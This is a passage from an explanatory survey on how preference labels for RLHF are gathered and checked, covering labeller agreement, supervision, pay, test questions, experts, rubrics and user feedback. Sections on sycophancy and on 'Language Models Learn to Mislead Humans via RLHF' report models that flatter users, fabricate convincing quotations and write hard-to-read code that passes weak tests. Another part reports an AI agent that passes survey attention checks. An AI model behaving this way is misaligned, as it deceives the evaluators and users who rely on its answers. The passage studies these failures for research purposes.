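The agreement figures fit this suspicion, since labellers who share a shortcut will agree with each other more than with people who don't use it. On Reddit summaries, a researcher and a labeller made the same choice 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Two labellers agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for researchers and labellers, but the table in its appendix gives that figure for pairs of labellers.) The gap between 38% and 46% comes from only 100 comparisons, so it could be chance.

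The same arrangement worked well for a simpler question, so a pool of labellers that is good enough for one kind of comparison can fail at another. When labellers picked the happiest continuation of a story, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. Labellers agreed with researchers slightly more often than with each other on this task.

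### What OpenAI did differently in 2020

For the second project, Stiennon and colleagues took over much of the supervision themselves:

1. The researchers compared many summaries, hired a few labellers to do the same, and discussed their disagreements. Only then did they write instructions for a larger group.
2. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. OpenAI kept the people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
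3. Before seeing the original post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story would miss. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each person's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to estimate each labeller's quality and to show labellers where they had disagreed.
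5. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes made video calls. They kept good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

OpenAI paid labellers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. It recruited them through Upwork and two labelling services, one of which was again Scale AI, so a change of supplier can't fully explain what followed.

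Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one well-studied set of comparisons, and about 73% of the time across the training data. Going from 38% to 77% looks like a doubling, but the labellers were now choosing between two summaries instead of four, and chance alone would give 50%. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, allows a fairer comparison:

| Who is compared | 2019, four options | Corrected for chance | 2020, two options | Corrected for chance |
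|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

The researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. Labellers went from about a third of that level to matching it (their figure is higher, but within the margin of error). This is strong evidence that the new regime brought labellers closer to the researchers' standard, though it doesn't show which step was responsible.

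It is harder to say how this affected the finished model, because Stiennon and colleagues made other changes too. They used models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, restricted the length of summaries, and collected labels in large batches instead of continuously. They also gave PPO a separate network for estimating future reward, so that training this estimate would not damage the policy, and began reinforcement learning from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries.

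That starting point strongly affects copying. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried it, and their version copied whole sentences on Reddit only 6% of the time, even with the old labellers. Better labelling therefore can't be the only reason copying fell.

A better clue is how training on the labels changed copying. In 2019, reinforcement learning made models copy more, regardless of the starting model. In 2020, the share of two-word sequences taken from the post fell slightly for the larger model, from 49% to 46%, but rose for the smaller one, from 49% to 53%. Trained labellers also gave low ratings to summaries that merely repeated sentences from a Reddit post.

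But on news articles, even the trained labellers preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, with the strongest preferences of this kind, and found that 13 of the human summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written these summaries as highlights for people who had already seen the headline. Some of what looked like laziness in 2019 may therefore have been sound judgement about bad reference summaries.

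All this supervision was expensive. The training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own.

Redesigning the task can also help labellers give useful feedback. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe a problem with a summary instead of picking the best of several flawed ones, because people who disagree about the worst flaw may still accept that each other's complaint is valid. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise short passages of a novel, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Trained labellers could judge each step without reading the novel, and the researchers estimated that each piece of feedback would otherwise have been more than 50 times as expensive. However, a labeller who sees only summaries can't notice what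 an earlier summary left out.

### Two ways to choose labellers

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they had collected preferences for a general assistant. They had made nearly opposite bets on selection:

| | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A four-part screening | Spot-checks of workers' writing |
| Main contributors | About 40 contractors | About 20 crowdworkers, who gave some 80% of the data |
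| Meaning of "better" | Detailed guidelines | Mostly left to the worker |
| Source of prompts | Mostly OpenAI's customers | The labellers' own conversations with the model |

Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's labellers by how closely they agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive, how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers', and how well they answered delicate requests. They used soft cutoffs of roughly 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of six out of seven for the written answers. They also asked candidates for which cultural groups or topics they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

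To test whether the model had learned only the screened labellers' tastes, the researchers hired more people from the same suppliers without screening them, and kept their judgements out of the training data. These held-out labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labellers. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the gap is probably real, and at first sight it suggests that screening was counterproductive.

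The two groups may not have faced equally hard comparisons. The held-out group evaluated finished models, sometimes comparing InstructGPT with the much weaker GPT-3, whereas the training data included many answers from similar models. In the summarisation project, agreement varied widely with how close the two summaries were, so a modest difference in difficulty could produce a gap of five points. OpenAI also changed the instructions, telling labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

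Screening might even lower agreement among the people who pass. It selected people who notice subtle harms that others overlook, and such people have more to disagree about. Unscreened labellers who all favoured the longer answer, by contrast, would agree often. The unscreened labellers' 77.3% agreement rate is therefore no evidence that their labels were better, and OpenAI didn't test this by training a model on them.

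The held-out group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labellers did. In another test, the researchers divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. Differences in individual taste therefore lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, at least among people who had passed the same screening and read the same guidelines.

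Close supervision can also spread mistakes, because labellers who follow instructions faithfully will reproduce any errors in them. Since these errors reach every labeller, they are less likely to cancel out than one careless labeller's mistakes. OpenAI told its labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked the finished model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction was partly to blame.

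### Anthropic's crowd of twenty

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked workers to chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good a use of its money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the company invited only US workers with the platform's "master" qualification. A wider, international pool had produced noticeably worse conversations, though the researchers judged this from spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

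The company's researchers looked at the most prolific workers and kept those who wrote varied, sophisticated conversations. They didn't test any worker's choices, but conjectured that good writers would also be good judges. They then talked to this group daily on Slack and discussed difficult cases.

So the crowd was smaller than OpenAI's team. If 20 people supplied 80% of the roughly 162,000 comparisons in the final dataset, each made about 6,500 on average. That is probably too few people to gain much from combining many independent judgments. A quirk shared by a few of them would have affected a large part of the data.

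When Bai and colleagues later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time. They call this agreement poor, though they suspect the sample was unusually hard. The low figure is consistent with signs of wrong labels later found in HH-RLHF, which comes from the same body of data.

The models still improved. In conversations that professional writers had prepared, crowdworkers preferred the finished model's reply to the writer's about 56% of the time. These crowdworkers were much like those who had trained the model, so this result partly measures how well it had learned to please such workers. Other tests provide some independent support. On a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the company's reward models chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people. Tuning also made the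 larger models more truthful on a public test.

Volume can explain much of this. By the break-even formula for labels with random errors, one label with 73% agreement, as in OpenAI's summarisation data, is worth about three with 63% agreement. Anthropic had about two and a half times as many comparisons as OpenAI had used for summaries, which nearly makes up the difference. This is only a rough check because the two tasks are so different, but it suggests that Anthropic's approach was reasonable. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which would be expected if training had averaged out some of the workers' random errors.

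The reward model could not average out mistakes that the workers shared. The instructions said that lying isn't helpful and warned about invented websites, yet workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. The reward model's worst failure on the separate test came on a question about how American presidential elections work, where it scored a polished explanation with wrong numbers far above an honest "I don't know".

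Neither company trained the same model on labels from screened and unscreened people doing the same comparisons, which would settle the value of screening. Anthropic's results show that a developer can greatly improve an untuned model without testing its labellers' judgement. Testing might still have improved the results further, and the dead links suggest where it could have helped.

### Pay, speed and care

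Paying people more may not make their work better. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to sort images and solve word puzzles. Higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. Workers on higher rates also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. Workers who had to complete a quota to be paid did better work, for less money, than workers paid for each item.

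Sorting images is very different from judging chatbot answers, and Mechanical Turk has changed since 2009, but the incentive to rush is at least as strong for comparisons. A labeller who earns 20 cents per comparison makes $6 an hour by spending two minutes on each, and $72 an hour by clicking an answer every ten seconds.

Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush. Anthropic had about 15 regular workers from Upwork, who could earn by the hour, and about 15 on Mechanical Turk, who earned by the task. The Mechanical Turk group produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week, or four to six times as many per person as the Upwork group. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay. This is an impression from running the programme rather than an experimental result, since workers chose their own platform and the Mechanical Turk group also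 opted to do more work.

An hourly wage doesn't reward care either, so the employer still has to check the work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically as a contract between a company and a preference labeller whose effort it can't observe. The model supports paying a bonus to labellers who do well on a checked sample of their work, and implies that the bonus and the checking only work together. OpenAI's arrangement in 2020 was similar, but the reward was continued employment rather than a bonus.

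### Hidden test questions

Developers usually check labellers by mixing comparisons with known answers into the ordinary work. Suppose a developer gives each labeller ten of these and keeps anyone who gets at least eight right. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time, while a careful labeller who gets 90% of such questions right passes 93% of the time. But if the test questions are as ambiguous as real comparisons, so that a careful labeller gets only 75% right, that labeller fails almost half the time. Test questions therefore have to be clear-cut, which means they mostly catch people who aren't reading.

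Test comparisons also take a long time to identify poor labellers. If one comparison in 20 is a test, a labeller has judged 200 comparisons by the tenth test. This delay hurt the 2019 summarisation project, which retrained its reward model repeatedly as new labels came in. By the time Scale AI identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used in training. Collecting labels in batches, as OpenAI did the following year, leaves time to remove bad ones before training.

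Scale AI built its test questions from summaries by the untuned model. As training changed the model's style, its newer summaries looked different from those in the tests, so an observant worker could have told which comparisons were tests. Worse, the company selected questions on which several trusted labellers agreed. If those labellers also used copying as a shortcut, everyone who did the same would have passed.

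In open conversation, this kind of checking can penalise good labellers. Anthropic had crowdworkers review each other's choices and found that those who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores, because the model's two replies were harder to tell apart. Dismissing the lowest scorers would have removed some of the most useful workers. The method is even less suitable for feedback from the public. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that a company can't insert test questions among queries that users write themselves.

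### Drift, fatigue and a way to raise the alarm

Labellers' standards can shift over months of work. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and found that the scores drifted as the model changed and labellers adjusted to what they were seeing. Comparisons are less prone to this drift because labellers see both answers together, but their criteria can still change.

To detect changes in labellers' standards, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a summary from a fixed baseline model and a human-written one in most batches. If labellers began to favour one side more often than before, their standards had probably changed. The rate at which they preferred each side stayed roughly constant.

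This check detects a change of taste better than it detects fatigue. Suppose labellers normally prefer the human-written summary 60% of the time, and a third of them get so tired that they click at random. The rate falls only to 57%, which is easy to mistake for noise. Giving labellers some comparisons twice would reveal fatigue more clearly. Fatigue is a plausible danger, since InstructGPT's labellers mostly told OpenAI that they enjoyed the task, but some found it repetitive.

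Labellers can also help supervise the training by reporting faults. During the 2019 project, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that kept the model's language natural. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Labellers did so correctly, but the error turned their low ratings into high rewards, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run, like the cord that lets workers at a Toyota factory stop the production line. A chat room that includes the researchers is a weaker version of this safeguard.

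### Labellers who ask a chatbot

Since 2023, employers have had a new reason to suspect that some of the labels they pay people for come from language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to shorten the abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's writing. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

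The sample was small, and summarising is the kind of task people give to chatbots. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that the rate of model use was about 30% when workers got no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making it inconvenient, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Summaries written with a model's help were good but similar to each other. Those written without one left out more of the essential information, so a developer who wants human judgement may have to accept work that looks worse.

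More recent evidence comes mainly from surveys. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants on a research platform admitted using a language model to answer open-ended questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that filled in whole surveys and passed 99.8% of the attention checks. Passing an attention check may therefore no longer show that a person was reading.

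None of these studies measured how often people use a model to choose between two answers. Labellers have less reason to cheat on comparisons because clicking takes less effort than writing, but the cheating is also harder to detect because a click gives a classifier no text to examine. OpenAI asked labellers to write down what each summary meant before choosing. Those notes would once have been decent evidence of careful reading, but a chatbot can now write them.

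Cheating of this kind would also raise scores on most of the usual quality measures. Two labellers who consult the same chatbot will agree with each other more often, contradict themselves less and do well on clear-cut test questions. A developer who rewards agreement could end up selecting the labellers who rely most on chatbots.

The Skywork team openly allowed labellers to use language models, and doing so isn't always cheating. It becomes a problem when the developer paying for the labels doesn't know. At the prices in Skywork's sample budget, the developer would be paying 50 cents for a judgement it could have bought directly from a language model for five cents.

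## What domain experts add, and where non-experts go wrong

A labeller who can't tell which of two answers is correct still has to choose one, so they choose based on which is longer, more fluent, more confident, or closer to what they already believed. These cues have some value, since people who understand a subject often write about it with more assurance, but they cause problems when training rewards them.

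Suppose an untuned model sounds confident in half of its answers. It is right in 80% of those and 50% of the rest, or 65% overall. Labellers who trust confidence will usually choose well. But the model can learn to sound confident without learning any new facts. Once all its answers sound confident, it is still right 65% of the time, while labellers trust it as though it were right 80% of the time.

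### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different faults affect people's overall opinion of a text. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

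Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers included some answers to a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. This attention check suggests that the crowdworkers read the answers, but not that they could tell whether they were accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either assertively or cautiously, and marked about 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. Cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter, yet crowdworkers thought they contained more. The researchers knew what they were testing and weren't specialists in every topic, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

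Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings, but it differed from them in many ways besides its use of RLHF.

### Agreement with the user

A labeller may also favour the answer that agrees with the person asking. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the labeller's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to win.

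The researchers then tested whether a good argument could persuade people of a falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, a model wrote 4,096 answers agreeing with it, and a preference model (another name for a reward model) picked the best. Crowdworkers without internet access compared that answer with one that explained the mistake. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible. The answers flattered an imaginary user, not the crowdworkers, so vanity can't explain the crowdworkers' errors. They either shared the misconception or couldn't tell which answer was right.

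The preference model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human choices, had the same weakness. It scored the flattering answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, and above an explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The effect on the finished model was mixed. Some forms of flattery increased during reinforcement learning, but flattery was already present before that stage.

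Newer evidence suggests that labellers prefer answers that agree with the user less strongly than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did with how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

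The datasets differed most on false claims about morals or relationships. Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4, while Community Alignment's labellers slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers suggest that Community Alignment's focus on diverse values may have led its labellers to judge answers differently. But the three datasets also contained different prompts and answers, and Arena's voters judged replies to their own messages.

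### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains on rewards that imitate hurried human judgement. In one task, the policy answered questions about a story and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read.

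The other task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. In a pilot, evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved more of their answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
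|---|---|---|---|
| Stories; reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories; reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming; two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The tuned model fabricated more convincing quotations and statistics from the stories. In programming, it wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

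Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on these experiments but found serious faults in them, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model also never saw the stories, so it couldn't recognise correct answers and the policy couldn't learn to give them.

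They reran the version with Arena votes, using the newer Llama 3.1, complete stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

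The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the danger, which they say has already appeared in products tuned on user feedback. Their correction also fits the general mechanism. A reward model needs access to the story to reward correct answers rather than merely persuasive arguments. Labellers may benefit in the same way from more time, better sources or knowledge of the subject.

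### What NVIDIA's specialists added

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons for which NVIDIA hired specialists. Science labellers needed a relevant degree, code labellers needed work experience as software engineers, and multilingual labellers had to be fluent in the language. All were allowed to search the web but not to use language models.

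The researchers trained reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which consist largely of comparisons with a correct choice:

| Training data | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
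| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The science labels did about as well as the general ones with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. Expertise may have made each label more informative, but the science prompts may also resemble the benchmarks more closely.

The code result suggests taking care over what experts are asked to judge. On RM-Bench's code questions, the model trained on software engineers' labels scored 65.5%, while the model trained on science labels scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was their own instructions, which told the engineers to consider comments and coding style. The benchmark counts only whether the code works. Judging readability is useful to programmers, but it is different from judging whether the code is correct.

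Specialist labels didn't remove the bias towards longer answers either. The reward model trained on general, science and code labels scored a concise correct answer above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, this fell to 59.8%. The multilingual model was much less sensitive to length, which may be due as much to the prompts and answers in its training data as to its labellers.

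Training with the English reward model raised Llama 3.3's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 80.7 with an older NVIDIA reward model. But the English reward model was trained on more than three times as many comparisons, so the improvement can't be attributed to expertise.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

MultiPref allows a more direct comparison, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 response pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Their verdicts differed on 23.6% when pairs that only one group called a tie are included.

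Chance alone could produce a reversal rate of this size. Suppose all four labellers come from the same pool, each is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. Leaving ties aside, the share of such comparisons on which the two pairs contradict each other is

$$\frac{2q^2(1-q)^2}{\big(q^2+(1-q)^2\big)^2}$$

With $q$ at 82%, this is about 9%. The 9.2% therefore shows that labels depend on who happens to give them, but not that experts noticed something crowdworkers missed.

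Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. This hints at a real difference between the groups, because the judges shouldn't consistently agree more with one group if the two are interchangeable. But the gap could also arise if the experts were less consistent, and the two experts on a comparison gave different verdicts half of the time.

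An older dataset shows a much larger gap. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was between 0.01 and 0.07, depending on which quality they were rating. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A language model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

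The crowdworkers' ratings were not random, since one crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other more than the experts did in their first round, before the experts saw each other's scores and rated the summaries again. A developer who judged the groups by agreement in a single round would have chosen the crowd.

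It is unclear what the crowdworkers were measuring. Their ratings depended partly on the article but hardly at all on which of 16 systems had summarised it, so they would have been useless for ranking the systems. The mismatch is strange, since even a casual reader ought to recognise a garbled summary. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause but notes that the two groups also worked under different procedures.

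None of these studies trains two otherwise identical models on the same comparisons, one with expert labels and one with crowd labels. Jha conjectures that the disagreements would affect a reward model but didn't train one. MultiPref's data would allow the experiment with reward models, since it includes both groups' labels for the same answers. Without such an experiment, the case for experts rests on their ability to spot particular errors, not on a direct measurement of how much their labels improve the trained model.

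### Checkable answers and matters of taste

Expertise helps most when judging an answer depends on specialist knowledge. For *RouterWorld* (2026), six experts checked answers to problems that mostly had a known solution. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), two physicians assessed 80 outputs from simulated doctors. Ten physicians judged answers to medical questions for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark from 2025, physicians judge whether an answer about health meets a written criterion, such as advising emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

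| Judgement | Who made it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer match the known solution? | Six experts | 95% |
| Is the diagnosis right? | Two physicians | 91% |
| Is the medical answer correct? | Ten physicians | 84% |
| Does the answer meet the HealthBench criterion? | Usually two physicians per case | 78% |
| Which of five grades does the diagnosis deserve? | The same two physicians as for the diagnosis | 71% |
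| Which MultiPref answer is better, or is it a tie? | Two experts per comparison | 50% |

Agreement falls as the judgement becomes less factual, though part of the drop is due to the larger number of options. The HealthBench figure is also less impressive than it looks, because physicians judged 77% of the criteria to be met. Two physicians would therefore agree about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa is only about 0.37.

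Some physicians grade more strictly than others, but differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no effect when physicians worked within their own specialty, though they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split verdict, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Better prompts might therefore resolve some disagreements that using more qualified physicians would not, although missing context explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

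Professional knowledge can also be narrow. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), a gastroenterologist compared two systems on 41 cases and rated them "comparable" on 22, most of which were outside gastroenterology. Declining to choose was probably wise, but a dataset that forces a choice would have recorded the doctor's guesses on those 22 cases as preferences.

A degree gives someone little authority on matters of taste. A physicist can tell a developer that the sky doesn't get its colour from the sea, but has no special insight into how warm an explanation for a child should be. Some professions, such as editing, do train taste, but their members can reasonably differ. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats such differences between experts as something to study rather than as errors to remove.

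### The price of expertise, and the AI alternative

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge answers about text and images, offered experts $250 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute comparison costs about $42. If an ordinary human label costs 50 cents and an AI label costs 5 cents, one expert comparison costs as much as 83 ordinary human labels or more than 800 AI labels.

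If errors are random and new answers cost nothing, the break-even formula implies that a 50-cent labeller who is right more than about 55% of the time is a better buy than even a flawless expert at $42. Most people do much better than that on ordinary questions, so paying experts for comparisons on those questions makes little sense.

Paying for experts can be well worth it on hard questions, and it is worth almost any price once cheaper labellers are wrong more often than not. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments were right 57 to 69% of the time before RLHF and 42 to 54% of the time after it. They judged single answers under unusual conditions, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but they show how cheap labels can lose their value as a model gets better at sounding right.

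AI feedback is usually the cheapest option, but its quality depends heavily on the task. The AI judges that Jha tested on MultiPref, which could also choose a tie, matched the experts' majority verdict only 43 to 47% of the time and the crowdworkers' 47 to 54%. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the judges' choice on 24 to 45% of comparisons.

AI judges do much better when they have something definite to check. In *RouterWorld*, an AI judge matched the consensus of the six experts 92% of the time. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared an AI grader with physicians on 1,296 judgements about whether a medical answer met a criterion. The AI matched the majority of three physicians 94.5% of the time, while individual physicians matched a verdict based on their colleagues' judgements 92.3% of the time.

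Physicians had written the criteria, so the AI grader had the simpler job of deciding whether an answer met them. The results therefore don't show that the AI is a better doctor than the physicians. Developers may still find this division of labour attractive, because it uses physicians' scarce knowledge to write the criteria and leaves the repetitive grading to a machine.

### From choosing answers to writing rubrics

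This division of labour explains much of the move towards expert-written rubrics in 2025 and 2026. A physician who spends ten minutes on each comparison can complete six in an hour, all between answers that the policy may soon stop producing. If the physician spends that hour writing a rubric instead, an AI grader can apply it to every later answer to the same prompt.

HealthBench's rubrics show how detailed this work is. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions. The grading used 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. About 70% described something the answer should contain, and the rest something it should avoid. GPT-4.1 checked each criterion separately.

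Physicians wrote 85% of these criteria to apply to only one conversation each. A rubric can therefore grade any number of answers to one question, but a new question usually needs new criteria. Covering many subjects is still expensive, which is one reason to have language models draft rubrics and reserve experts for the difficult parts.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes one way to do this for a related task, sorting remarks into categories. Several language models first label the data, and experts see only the cases where the models disagree. The experts choose a label and explain their choice, and a language model uses their explanations to revise the category definitions. This saves a lot of expert time, but if all the models make the same mistake, no expert sees it.

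Experts need clear wording as much as anyone else does. The experts labelling for *Multimodal RewardBench* were unanimous on 61% of correctness judgements at first, and on 75% after several pilots and revisions of the instructions. Two groups of physicians who graded the same answers for *ClinConsensus* (2026) tended to disagree over answers that were broadly plausible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

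Training on badly chosen criteria can also give a model the faults that experts are supposed to catch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model on the resulting scores. After 1,000 steps, it agreed with users inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained on versions of the criteria that played down those values. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so a typical rubric would probably have a smaller one.

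### When experts can't judge either

Experts who can't check an answer are no better placed to judge it than anyone else. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study knew Python and could run the code, yet they accepted almost half of the tuned model's wrong programs. With more time, they would presumably have caught more. But some answers can't be checked in any realistic amount of time, because they draw on several fields or depend on events that haven't happened yet.

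Rubrics don't solve this problem, since experts can only write down criteria they know. A reviewer may require that a treatment plan cite trials and discuss side effects, but a policy can learn to meet both requirements with a plan that doesn't work.

Researchers have proposed having other models help human judges by breaking a task into steps, writing tests, criticising an answer or debating both sides of it. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such methods don't test them on subtle, misleading errors. They got better results when they based the reward on actual correctness, such as whether a program passed its full set of tests. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. But this is possible only where someone can build the test. When a treatment's effects take ten years to appear, an expert's label is based on which plan sounds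 better to the expert.

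## Free feedback from users and volunteers

Users who rate answers to their own questions know why they asked, while a hired labeller has to guess. For example, someone who asks for help with a letter to a landlord knows the landlord and will find out whether the letter worked. Users also bring tasks the company didn't think of, and they rate the current model's answers, so their labels stay current in a way that a purchased dataset doesn't.

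Users and volunteers are also a far more varied group than paid labellers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people, using 149 languages, had voted on the public site now called Arena by January 2024. It lists 143 people and one language for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

A developer who relies on free labels can't control who responds or when. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy the user, 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up, and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Then 56% of the feedback is negative. Adding more users won't change that figure, because the new ones click at the same rates.

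This kind of self-selection is fairly harmless if the rates are the same for every answer. Let $s$ be the rate at which satisfied users click and $t$ the rate for dissatisfied users. Among the people who click,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{up})}{P(\text{down})} = \log\frac{P(\text{satisfied})}{P(\text{dissatisfied})} + \log\frac{s}{t}$$

The last term shifts every answer's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of answers. But click rates that depend on an answer's content can distort the ranking. If satisfied users press thumbs-up three times as often for a kind word as for a correct spreadsheet formula, a reward model trained on the clicks adds log 3, or about 1.1 points, to the score for kindness. People can also deliberately manipulate a feedback channel that is open to anyone.

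### OpenAssistant's volunteers

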